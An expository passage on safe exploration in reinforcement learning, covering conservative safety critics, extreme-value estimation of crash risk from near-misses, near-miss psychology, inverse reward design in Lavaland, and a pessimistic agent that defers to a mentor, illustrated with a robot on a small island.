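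Designers can reduce this early harm by making a critic overestimate danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) took this approach and proved an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe at every stage of training. But a student that expects danger everywhere may stop improving. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* likewise found that heavy penalties for early mistakes can keep a student overcautious.

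The student uses changes in the critic's predicted cost to learn which way to adjust its actions. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) explain that if the critic raises its predictions everywhere, the predicted cost can become too flat to guide the student. Their Uncertain Safety Critic instead raises them mainly where it is uncertain, especially where it also predicts above-average cost. In one navigation task, its errors in the slope of the predicted cost were 83% smaller than an ordinary critic's.

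The headline figure of about 40% fewer violations seems to be relative to a student with no safety critic. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, the new critic reduced the average cost per episode from 9.50 to 6.01. A conservative critic reduced it further to 5.57, but earned a reward of 5.48, compared with 6.38 for the new critic. The new critic mostly offers a better balance between cost and reward.

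The program might also miss an isolated hazard, because it estimates costs for the cases it is least sure about from the nearest cases it is confident about. If the robot has walked on all the squares around the well at C4 but never on C4 itself, those squares make C4 look safe.

These methods count harm in different ways, so the figures below are not directly comparable.

| Method | What counts as a warning | Harm before it protects |
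|---|---|---|
| EPO-Safe | The oracle's bit | Two or three dangerous actions in each of four grid tasks, and none in the fifth |
| Intrinsic fear | A catastrophe | Falls during up to 14 runs in the hill task |
| Safety critic (2020) | An unsafe state | All failures during practice, which the 1% and 5% rates leave out |
| RLIF | A teacher's intervention | None, if every rescue comes in time |
| ADVICE | A failed ending | All crashes in 1,000 unprotected episodes |
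| Uncertain Safety Critic | A cost signal | Costs from the first episode, not counted separately |

The EPO-Safe figures come from the only set of runs that Gallego reports round by round. The agent probably took more unsafe actions in the text tasks, because it started with the same instructions that led to 50 improperly closed tickets in a single round.

Results for the finished student can fail to show this harm at all. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) measures how far students exceed their safety budget during training. In a task with a running humanoid, every method was within the budget by the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

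### Warnings from the teacher and from the environment

A rescue can teach the student about danger before any harm occurs if the teacher recognised the danger. The student has to trust that the rescue was needed, since it never finds out whether the accident would have happened.

Signals from the environment can help a robot learn about hazards that nobody anticipated. Suppose rotten boards cover the well at C4 and the teacher thinks they are solid. The robot drives onto them, they sag, and its tilt sensor registers a sudden lean. If the robot gets off in time, a critic can learn from this near-miss as it would from a rescue, even though the teacher didn't notice it. This still takes some prior knowledge, because somebody had to fit the sensor and decide that leaning was a bad sign.

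The student could also watch for surprises. If the ground tilts when the student expected it to be level, its model of the island is wrong, and it can notice this without knowing anything about boards or wells. But surprises can be harmless or even welcome, like a gate that turns out to be unlocked. The student will avoid a lot of safe ground if it treats every surprise as danger, but it will sometimes get hurt if it waits to find out which ones are harmful.

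The table compares four hazards on the island.

| Hazard | Warning from the teacher | Signal from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | Before the robot gets wet | Only when the robot is lost |
| Well under sagging boards | None | The robot tilts before it falls |
| Open well the teacher doesn't know about | None | Only when the robot is lost |
| Turtle eggs buried at C3 | None | None |

The first signal of the open well is the accident itself, so it can protect only later robots. The eggs are worse in one respect, because even the accident produces no signal. The robot detects nothing when it crushes them, continues to the goal and collects its full reward, and the teacher sees a successful run. More training would only make the student more confident that C3 is safe. It could learn otherwise only if someone discovered the eggs another way, for instance by digging.

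## Estimating accidents that have not happened from near-misses on the road

Near-misses can warn a student off particular moves, but if someone records how close each one came to harm, they can also estimate how often harm will follow, even where no accident has happened yet. Traffic researchers do this because near-misses are much more common than crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 US figure of 1.37 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one for every 73 million miles driven. It can take years of crash records to show that a junction is dangerous, and many crashes are never recorded.

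### The worst moment in each period

The usual measure of closeness is *time-to-collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. Anis and colleagues used a version that also works for cars that meet at an angle. It treats each vehicle as a circle, projects its path assuming constant acceleration and steering angle, and calculates when the circles would touch.

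Researchers divide their observations into periods and keep only the smallest time-to-collision from each. They negate it so that a larger number means more danger. For example, 2 seconds becomes −2 and half a second becomes −0.5. A crash occurs when this number reaches 0.

They keep only the worst values because a theorem describes how such values behave. Take the largest of many independent draws from the same distribution. As the number of draws grows, the largest one, suitably rescaled, can settle into only one family of distributions, whatever the original distribution was (if it settles at all). This family is the *generalised extreme value distribution*. Under it, the probability that the worst value in a period is at most x is

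F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The location μ sets roughly where the worst values lie, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. The tail is heavier than in this case if ξ is positive, while a negative ξ makes values above μ − σ/ξ impossible. The chance of a crash in one period is 1 − F(0).

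### One location, one scale and three answers

Suppose the location is −2 seconds and the scale is 0.5 seconds. A collision is then 2/0.5 = 4 scale units beyond the location, and the chance of a crash per period depends on the shape:

- Shape 0: 1 − exp(−e⁻⁴) ≈ 1.8%
- Shape −0.1: 1 − exp(−0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.6%
- Shape −0.25: the tail stops at −2 + 0.5/0.25 = 0, so the chance is zero

Over 1,000 periods, the three distributions give about 18 crashes, 6 crashes and none, respectively, but they look almost the same where most of the data are. The table shows how often the shortest time-to-collision in a period falls below a given value.

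| Worst time-to-collision | Shape 0 | Shape −0.1 | Shape −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 s | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Below 1.5 s | 30.8% | 29.4% | 27.1% |
| Below 1 s | 12.7% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Below 0.5 s | 4.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0 s (crash) | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

In 60 periods, an observer should expect about 18, 18 or 16 values below 1.5 seconds, depending on the shape, and these counts are too close to tell the shapes apart. Below half a second, the observer should expect about three, two or none. Whether the estimate is a crash every 55 periods or no crash ever therefore depends on a few observations, and one unusual driver could change it.

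### Twenty seconds of traffic at a time

Anis and colleagues applied the method to recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, whose sensors log the movements of the vehicles around them ten times a second. They chose six stretches of road, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, too short to divide into periods, so they treated each pair of vehicles on conflicting paths as a period of its own. This gave them 45 to 108 worst values per site, and 422 in all. The minimum recommended in an earlier guideline is 30.

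The model is hierarchical and Bayesian. Each site has its own parameters, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so data from other sites can inform the estimates for a site with few data. The location and scale parameters can also vary with the speed and acceleration of the two vehicles. In all three cities, the version with both features fitted the data best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

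The shape was much harder to estimate. For Phoenix, the simplest model estimated it at −0.546, and a model that took account of speed and acceleration estimated it at 0.015. In the worked example, a change of 0.1 cut the chance of a crash by two thirds. With the simplest model's average estimates, the tail ends 0.02 seconds past the point of collision and the chance of a crash is about 0.05% per pair. Its 95% interval for the shape, from −0.68 to −0.42, includes values at which that tail would end before the point of collision. At one San Francisco site, the best-fitting model's interval for the shape ran from 0.20 to 0.92. In the worked example, that range would give a crash chance of 5% to 17%.

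Nobody could check the estimates against real crashes because Waymo had removed the exact places and dates from the data, so Anis and colleagues compared predicted and observed near-misses at different levels of severity. Across the six sites, the model predicted about 83 near-misses below 0.9 seconds, and there were 76. Below 0.2 seconds, it predicted 4.8, and there were two. The model seems to overestimate the number of the most severe cases, though two events are very little evidence. The researchers could not make the comparison any closer to a crash than 0.1 seconds, because they had counted only values between 0.1 and 3 seconds as near-misses.

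This data also meets the theorem's assumptions only loosely. The theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws, but readings taken a tenth of a second apart from the same two cars are far from independent. Earlier studies used periods of 2 to 20 minutes.

Extreme value methods have done better elsewhere, predicting crash frequency more accurately than regression models in earlier work cited by *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026). That paper applies a related technique to simulated traffic, fitting a curve to the tail of the near-miss distribution instead of to the worst value per period. The follow-up to the Waymo study, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), estimates crash risk along whole corridors. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), the follow-up adds road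 features and near-misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure.

### Hazards that are not on the scale

These estimates are valid only if harm lies on the same continuous scale as the near-misses, so that coming within 0.3 seconds of a collision is a milder case of having one. This is an assumption even for crashes between cars. If most near-misses involve attentive drivers who brake late, and most crashes involve drivers who never looked up, then data on near-misses may be of little use for estimating crashes. Time-to-collision also measures only how close two vehicles are to contact, not how much damage the contact would do. At the slowest of the six sites, the vehicles in near-misses were moving at about 1 metre per second, so most collisions there would probably have done little more than dent a bumper.

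The estimate covers only the kinds of hazard that the researchers include. Anis and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists to keep the analysis simple, so their estimate of crash risk excludes the risk of hitting them. The first study also covered only conflicts between vehicles, and someone had to decide to add roadside infrastructure in the second.

On the small island, the matching scale is the robot's distance from the nearest water. A log of how close each robot came to the sea might help estimate how often robots will drown. But the unmarked well at C4 is two squares from the sea, the farthest a robot can get on this island, so a robot about to fall into the well counts as one of the safest in the log.

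ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) is a standard for vehicles that depend on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings. It treats unknown hazards as a separate class. It covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because the specification omits an uncommon road sign. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. One clause covers the evaluation of known scenarios. A separate clause on unknown scenarios calls for an evaluation of the risk that remains from the hazardous ones. Another clause covers monitoring after the vehicles are in use.

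The standard's example targets include an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. This test doesn't need a list of hazards or a scale, but it loses the main advantage of near-misses, that they are common. If a car drives for 10,000 hours without hazardous behaviour, and such events would occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is still about one every 3,300 hours. The test drivers also have to recognise hazardous behaviour, which would be a problem with the turtle eggs at C3.

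### Near-misses mistaken for successes

People also learn from near-misses, but they often conclude that the danger was exaggerated. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Although only luck separated the near-miss from the failure, participants gave the manager with the near-miss about the same ratings as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one who failed.

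In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one experiment, a computer exercise, they planned operations one day at a time and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Everyone received the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. People who had near-miss information made the riskier choice more often.

Some relief after a near-miss can be reasonable, because each escape is weak evidence that the danger is smaller than feared. Suppose someone thinks that a trip is equally likely to have a 40% or a 5% chance of wrecking the vehicle. One safe trip should lower their overall estimate from 22.5% to about 18.5%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

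People's response to a near-miss also depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied this in settings such as hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People became complacent when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged them to take precautions. The first interpretation seems to come more naturally. According to *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, such professionals are almost alone in routinely treating near-misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

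A human teacher could make the same mistake. After watching a robot safely cross the sagging boards at C4, the teacher might take this as evidence that the boards will hold, and worry less about the next robot. A student that learns from the teacher's interventions would then get fewer warnings about C4 after the near-miss than before it.

### What near-miss reporting requires

Many organisations try to correct for this by asking staff to report near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study by Madsen. When NASA's leaders strengthened the safety climate and stressed the importance of its projects, staff recorded more of the near-misses and made better use of them to improve operations. Talking about safety was not enough, because employees notice what their managers really value. The space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003, killing its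 crew of seven, launched during a period when staff reported few near-misses.

A low number of reports is therefore hard to interpret, since it can mean that little is going wrong or that people have stopped reporting. Reports are also a poor basis for an estimate like the one for roads, because they cover only what somebody noticed and was willing to write down. Waymo's sensors, by contrast, log every vehicle they detect, whether or not anyone was alarmed.

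Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call for near-miss reporting in organisations that use AI systems as well. They want reporting channels that take little effort to use, protection for people who raise concerns, and a fixed routine for turning reports into new tests, changed interfaces and revised policies. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not test whether this would reduce accidents. The fixed routine does address the problem that Dillon and Tinsley found, because somebody has to examine the event even if everyone involved remembers it as a success.

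Reports can also cover hazards that no scale measures. Someone who sees the boards sag can write "the ground moved at C4" without knowing there is a well underneath or having a sensor that detects wells. The next robot benefits only if somebody reads the report, lifts the boards and adds C4 to the teacher's list.

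## A designer who never mentioned lava

Several of the methods above fail when a hazard has no penalty, because the student assumes the hazard is harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the student should instead treat the omission as missing information.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for these types of terrain and tests it in a training world that contains no others. The robot then works somewhere with lava. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava, because she gave it no reason to avoid it.

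### What a stated reward is evidence of

Inverse reward design, or IRD, treats Alice's stated reward as evidence about her true one, which the robot never sees. It assumes that the better a reward makes the robot behave in the training world, judged by her true reward, the more likely she is to write it. Her choice is therefore good evidence about grass and dirt but no evidence about lava, because the robot would have behaved the same way in training whether her reward penalised lava, ignored it or favoured it.

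The reward for a route is w · φ, where φ lists the route's features (such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses) and w gives the value of each feature. If Alice states the weights w̃ for the training world M̃, the probability that her true weights are w is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula has these parts:

- The stated reward w̃ enters through φ̃, the average features of the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in training.
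- The training world M̃ determines which routes exist.
- The number β is Alice's assumed competence. If β is 0, she picks a reward at random and the robot learns nothing from it. The higher β is, the more the robot trusts her choice.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ) over the behaviour that every reward she could have written would produce. Dividing by it means that her choice counts only in comparison with the alternatives.
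- The prior P(w) is what the robot believed before it saw her reward.

Let L be the value of a lava square. It affects a route's reward only through L times the number of lava squares crossed, which is zero for every route in a world without lava. L therefore drops out of both exp(β w · φ̃) and Z(w), and the robot's beliefs about lava stay exactly as they were. (This assumes that the prior treats each terrain separately. If the robot thought that all rough ground was alike, learning about grass would also change its view of lava.)

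For example, suppose that L is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, that the target earns 20 points and that each move costs 1. The robot can cross one lava square and arrive in four moves, for 16 + L points, or go round in eight, for 12 points. Imagine first that this lava had been in the training world after all. Alice could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route, and she chose the one that leads across. With β = 0.5, the probability of that choice is

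exp(0.5 × (16 + L)) / [exp(0.5 × (16 + L)) + exp(0.5 × 12)],

or about 5% if L is −10, 88% if L is 0 and almost 100% if L is +10. The robot's beliefs then depend on whether the training world contained the lava:

| Value of lava | Prior | No lava in training | Lava in training, Alice's reward leads across |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 45.7% |
| +10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 51.8% |

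The last column makes sense only if Alice knows what lava does. Suppose her training world contained rotten boards over a well, and she watched the robot drive towards them and saw nothing wrong. By the same calculation, the robot would become nearly certain that rotten boards are fine. IRD can help with hazards that were absent from the training world, but it treats an unsafe state that she left unmarked in that world as one she approved.

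### When the robot takes the detour

Now return to the original case, in which the robot meets lava for the first time after training and all three values are still equally likely. These are the points for each route:

| Route | L = −10 | L = 0 | L = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 6 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Round it | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average always crosses the lava, however short the detour. It would do the same if it were certain that lava was worth 0, so its uncertainty has no effect on its behaviour. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour whenever it adds fewer than 10 moves.

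The robot can't check every possible set of weights, so it draws a sample from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. If a disastrous value for lava has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the robot will plan as if that value were impossible.

The sampled rewards also need a common reference point. Adding the same amount to the reward of every route would not have changed Alice's choice, so the posterior does not determine that amount. One sample might rate every route 100 points lower than another does but rank them the same way. It would then always be the worst case, and the robot would ignore the other samples. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each sample. A baseline that sets the value of the starting state to zero makes a very uncertain robot inclined to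 stay where it is. In their tests, though, a baseline taken from typical behaviour in training worked best. They attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

They also compared choosing one worst-case set of weights for the whole route with choosing the worst set separately at each step. Choosing at each step is more cautious. It also proved much more reliable, because a single sample then only has to contain the worst value for one terrain, rather than for all of them at once.

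### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- **Side effects.** The robot has a detector for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appears in training.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the stated reward uses only the sensor that is fooled.
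- **Raw observations.** The robot has no terrain detectors. It sees 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The stated reward is a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, worth +1, +0.1 and −0.2.
- **Classifier.** A program first labels each square as target, dirt or grass, and the stated reward depends only on the label.

In the first two versions, a robot that combined IRD with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the reward literally did not. The results with raw observations were similar, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many linear formulas fit the three familiar terrains equally well, and some give lava a low value, so the worst-case planner avoided it.

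The classifier version was much harder for every method because the program labelled each lava square as something familiar before the robot evaluated it. There was a good chance that the program had labelled at least one lava square as the target.

The published results are bar charts without exact figures. In the copy in Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, the scale stops at 40% of runs for the first two versions and 80% for the other two. Even the literal robot must therefore have avoided the lava in most runs of the first two versions. This is less surprising given that lava covered only a twentieth of the map and the researchers had chosen the stated rewards at random, so some would have penalised lava by luck.

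### Familiar-looking dangers and harmless surprises

IRD works only if the robot's description of the world distinguishes the new hazard from what it saw in training. On the small island, a robot trained on solid ground might avoid an open well at C4 if it had a feature that distinguished holes from sand. But if the robot has only a camera image, D3 looks like any other sandy square despite the cable under it, so the robot has no reason to doubt what Alice's reward implies about sand.

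The robot also avoids things that would have been good for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a worst-case planner avoids as it does lava. In the example above, the detour gains 6 points if lava is worth −10, but it loses 4 if lava is worth nothing and 14 if lava is worth +10. Such caution may be worthwhile when the bad outcome destroys the robot, but a robot that often meets harmless new things will get little done.

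Since training provides no data on lava, how the robot treats it depends entirely on the prior. If someone removes −10 from the list of possible values, the worst case becomes 0 and the cautious robot drives straight across. If they add −1,000, it will accept a detour of up to 999 extra moves. More experience in the training world cannot correct either prior. Whoever chooses the prior therefore needs to know roughly how bad an unfamiliar thing can be, even if they don't know what lava is.

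Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Their robot considers only linear rewards, so it may be unable to represent the true one. If it saw terrain as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. Their model also assumes that the designer's errors are random, whereas real designers may repeat the same mistake. The robot in Lavaland knew where each move would take it, so it was cautious only about rewards. A robot that could slide on wet clay into the sea would need to be pessimistic about the effects of its moves as well.

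### Getting more from the designer

One remedy is to have the designer consider more worlds. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each of several training environments and combines them by the same kind of inference. Hadfield-Menell reports a test with 30 people on five small Lavaland maps, none of which contained every terrain. Participants saw the path the robot should take and moved sliders until it took that path. They finished sooner when they handled the maps one at a time than when they had to find one reward for all five, and the resulting rewards did better on 100 new maps. They also rated the one-at-a-time method easier, at 5.49 on average compared with 2.35. But if a terrain is missing from all five maps, the inference leaves the prior over its reward unchanged, however many people take part.

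The robot could also ask the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), a program asks the designer a series of questions, each a choice between a few possible rewards. In their example, a program buys flights for Alice, who prefers cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best option in training is a $7 nonstop flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks that flight, but she never notices that the reward doesn't penalize overnight flights, and the program later buys her one.

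Ordinary IRD would not be enough, because Alice's final reward shows only which flight she thought was best. To learn how she ranks the other flights, the program asks her to choose between two rewards that would both pick worse ones. The first would pick a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and navigating a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Offering the designer a few rewards at a time led to better choices in new situations than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further, and the program often recovered the true reward completely. But it planned for the average,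 so it was not especially cautious about anything still unknown. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with risk-averse planning.

These questions don't solve the lava problem. Alice judges each reward by the behaviour it produces in the training world. If that world has no lava, rewards that differ only in the value of lava produce the same behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues say their method cannot infer the value of a feature that is absent from training. They suggest choosing the training environments more actively, but then someone has to think of putting lava in one of them. The robot could instead wait to ask until it meets lava, which would work if it recognises the lava as new, can stop safely and has a designer who knows the answer.

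### Caution when learning from demonstrations

The same approach works when the robot infers the reward from what an expert does instead of what a designer writes. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), a simulated robot used its uncertainty about the reward to plan cautious routes. It avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and in all three its routes were less risky than those planned with related methods.

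Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured what such caution costs. Their program, QVIRL, estimates a whole range of plausible rewards from demonstrations. They tested it on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each, so the expert visited at most 25 squares. One version of the program maximised the average reward. The other maximised the average over the worst 10% of plausible rewards, which is a milder rule than planning for the single worst case. They did the same with ValueWalk, a slower method that estimates the range more accurately. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward:

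| Method | Planning | True reward | Average plausible reward | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |

Caution raised the worst-10% score by only 0.7 points for QVIRL and 2.2 for ValueWalk, and both gains are smaller than the standard errors. It also lowered QVIRL's average score by 16.8 points. The gains may be small partly because the prior gave an unvisited square an average value of −1, so the average-maximiser already had some reason to stay on familiar ground, unlike the robot in the lava example, whose prior averaged 0.

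Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the screen images of two Atari games. It scored about as well as a leading imitation method, but they did not test whether it would avoid anything new. In the grid experiments, they drew the true rewards from the same distribution that QVIRL used as its prior, and a designer who has never thought of lava cannot count on having a prior that accurate.

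## A pessimistic agent that avoids what has never happened before

The cautious robot in Lavaland was pessimistic only about rewards. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extended this pessimism to everything an agent does not know about its world. Their agent is a mathematical ideal with no list of dangers, and it can ask a mentor to act in its place. They proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to make a given event happen, even if nobody thought of that event in advance.

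### The worst case among plausible worlds

The agent starts with a large collection of *world-models*. Each is a program that takes everything that has happened so far, plus the next action, and outputs probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent assigns each model ν a starting probability w(ν) and updates this probability by Bayes' rule as it observes more.

To choose an action, it ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed share β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over this set:

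maximise over policies π: the minimum of V(π, ν) over the models ν in the set.

Here V is the expected future reward from following π in world ν, with later rewards weighted less. It lies between 0 and 1.

On the small island, suppose the robot has always followed the mentor's route along the shore and is considering a shortcut across C4, where the well is. It has three models left:

| World-model | Probability | Value of known route | Value of shortcut |
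|---|---|---|---|
| C4 is firm ground | 70% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C4 is soft sand | 24% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Entering C4 ends all reward | 6% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the average would take the shortcut, whose average value is 0.728. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 would also take it, because the first two models already cover 94% and the shortcut's worst case among them is 0.7. With β = 0.95, the agent has to include the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it stays on the known route.

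Pessimism discourages experiments, so the agent learns about new options mainly from its mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, where Y is the highest worst-case value of any policy available to the agent and Z is a random positive number. If X is 0.75, Y is 0.6 and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is 7.5%. The agent also defers whenever Y is 0, which means that every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

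Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that real rewards stay above some small positive number, so that Y can be 0 only finitely often.

### A copy of the world in which reward stops

Let μ be the true world, and let E be an event such as "the robot enters C4". The proof of the safety theorem uses a modified copy of μ, called μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

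1. **The agent considers the copy.** Its models include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and the true world must be one of them. If E is easy enough to check for, a program that simulates μ and also checks for E stays within the limits. The copy therefore has a positive starting probability. Call its ratio to the truth's starting probability c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).
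2. **No observation can refute the copy before E happens.** Until then, both worlds give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule scales them equally, so the copy always remains c_E times as probable as the truth.
3. **The truth probably stays plausible.** Misleading observations can make the true world look unlikely, but the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The reason is that the inverse of this probability behaves like a stake in a fair game. If it reached k times its starting value more than one time in k, a gambler could buy at the start, sell at that point and make money on average.
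4. **A plausible copy keeps the agent away from E.** The models outside the agent's set have a total probability below 1 − β. If the copy's probability is higher than that, the copy is in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent either finds an action with a better worst case or defers to the mentor.

The agent can therefore cause E first only if the truth's probability falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. By step 3, the chance of this is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)), so

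P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Suppose the true world starts with a probability of w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. The copy then starts at 0.00001. To keep the chance of failure at 5%, the designer needs

1 − β = 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000005,

so β has to be 0.9999995. At β = 0.95 the formula gives 1 − 5,000, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the true world. If that raised the truth's probability to 0.5, the designer could allow a 1 − β fifty times as large.

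Their theorem concerns one event E at a time, but its proof shows that the same 95% guarantee covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.001 together, including those that nobody has listed. The guarantee can fail only if the truth becomes too improbable, which does not depend on E. The number of events with a c_E this high is limited because probabilities add up to 1, which leaves room for at most 99,000 copies that start at 0.00001 or more.

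The agent needs more pessimism to avoid more complicated events. Under a common theoretical prior, each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's probability, so a c_E of 0.001 corresponds to about ten extra bits. If the event took 100 bits to describe, 1 − β would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³⁴.

### Heaven instead of hell

The agent leaves exploration to a mentor because, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved, agents that explore enough to become optimal in every computable world end up destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous ones. Their proof also relies on a copy of the real world, but in this copy one more try of some plan leads to heaven instead of ending all reward. It excludes real worlds that offer near-maximal reward for ever, but the three best-known algorithms with this guarantee, or a slightly weaker one, try everything even there. (One of the paper's authors wondered as a child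 whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.)

As an alternative, Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed Mentee, an agent that defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on 6.7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three thorough explorers.

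Mentee, however, is cautious only about exploring. Between requests for help it maximises average reward, and a wrong prediction could still lead it into a trap. The pessimistic agent's guarantee also covers the actions it chooses itself.

### Avoiding a danger without recognising it

Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to act when asked, without causing the catastrophe itself. It never judges the agent's actions and doesn't need to know what the catastrophe is, whereas the overseers of the Atari agents had to recognise each catastrophe before it happened.

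The designer doesn't need to describe the catastrophe either, but does need some idea of how hard it would be for a program to check for it, and has to set β accordingly.

This is how the difference plays out on the island, if the teacher knows about none of these hazards, the mentor's route runs down the west side and along the south shore, and β is high enough:

| Hazard | With an overseer | With a pessimistic agent and a mentor |
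|---|---|---|
| Well at C4 | The robot may fall in | The robot stays out, because the mentor never goes there |
| Turtle eggs at C3 | The robot may crush them | The robot stays off C3 unless the mentor crosses it |
| Cable at D3 | The robot may touch it | The mentor steers the robot into it |

The mentor's ignorance does no harm as long as its habits happen to be safe. But suppose the mentor takes a different route one day and drives the robot over the eggs. The reward continues as usual, which refutes the model in which entering C3 ends all reward. The guarantee for that event lapses, and the agent may now cross C3 whenever it is useful. (Strictly, "entering C3 for the second time" is a new event with its own copy of the world. It takes longer to describe, so only a more pessimistic agent would still hesitate.)

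A mentor can also complete a disaster that the agent has set up. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. "Heads" earns 1 and "tails" earns 0.5, so the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. If the mentor acted alone, an outside observer would probably never become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. With the agent involved, the observer is certain to become that sure, however close β is to 1. This is compatible with the theorem because, when β is close to 1, the mentor will probably make the choice that finally convinces the observer. Designers therefore have to trust the mentor even in situations it would never have got into alone.

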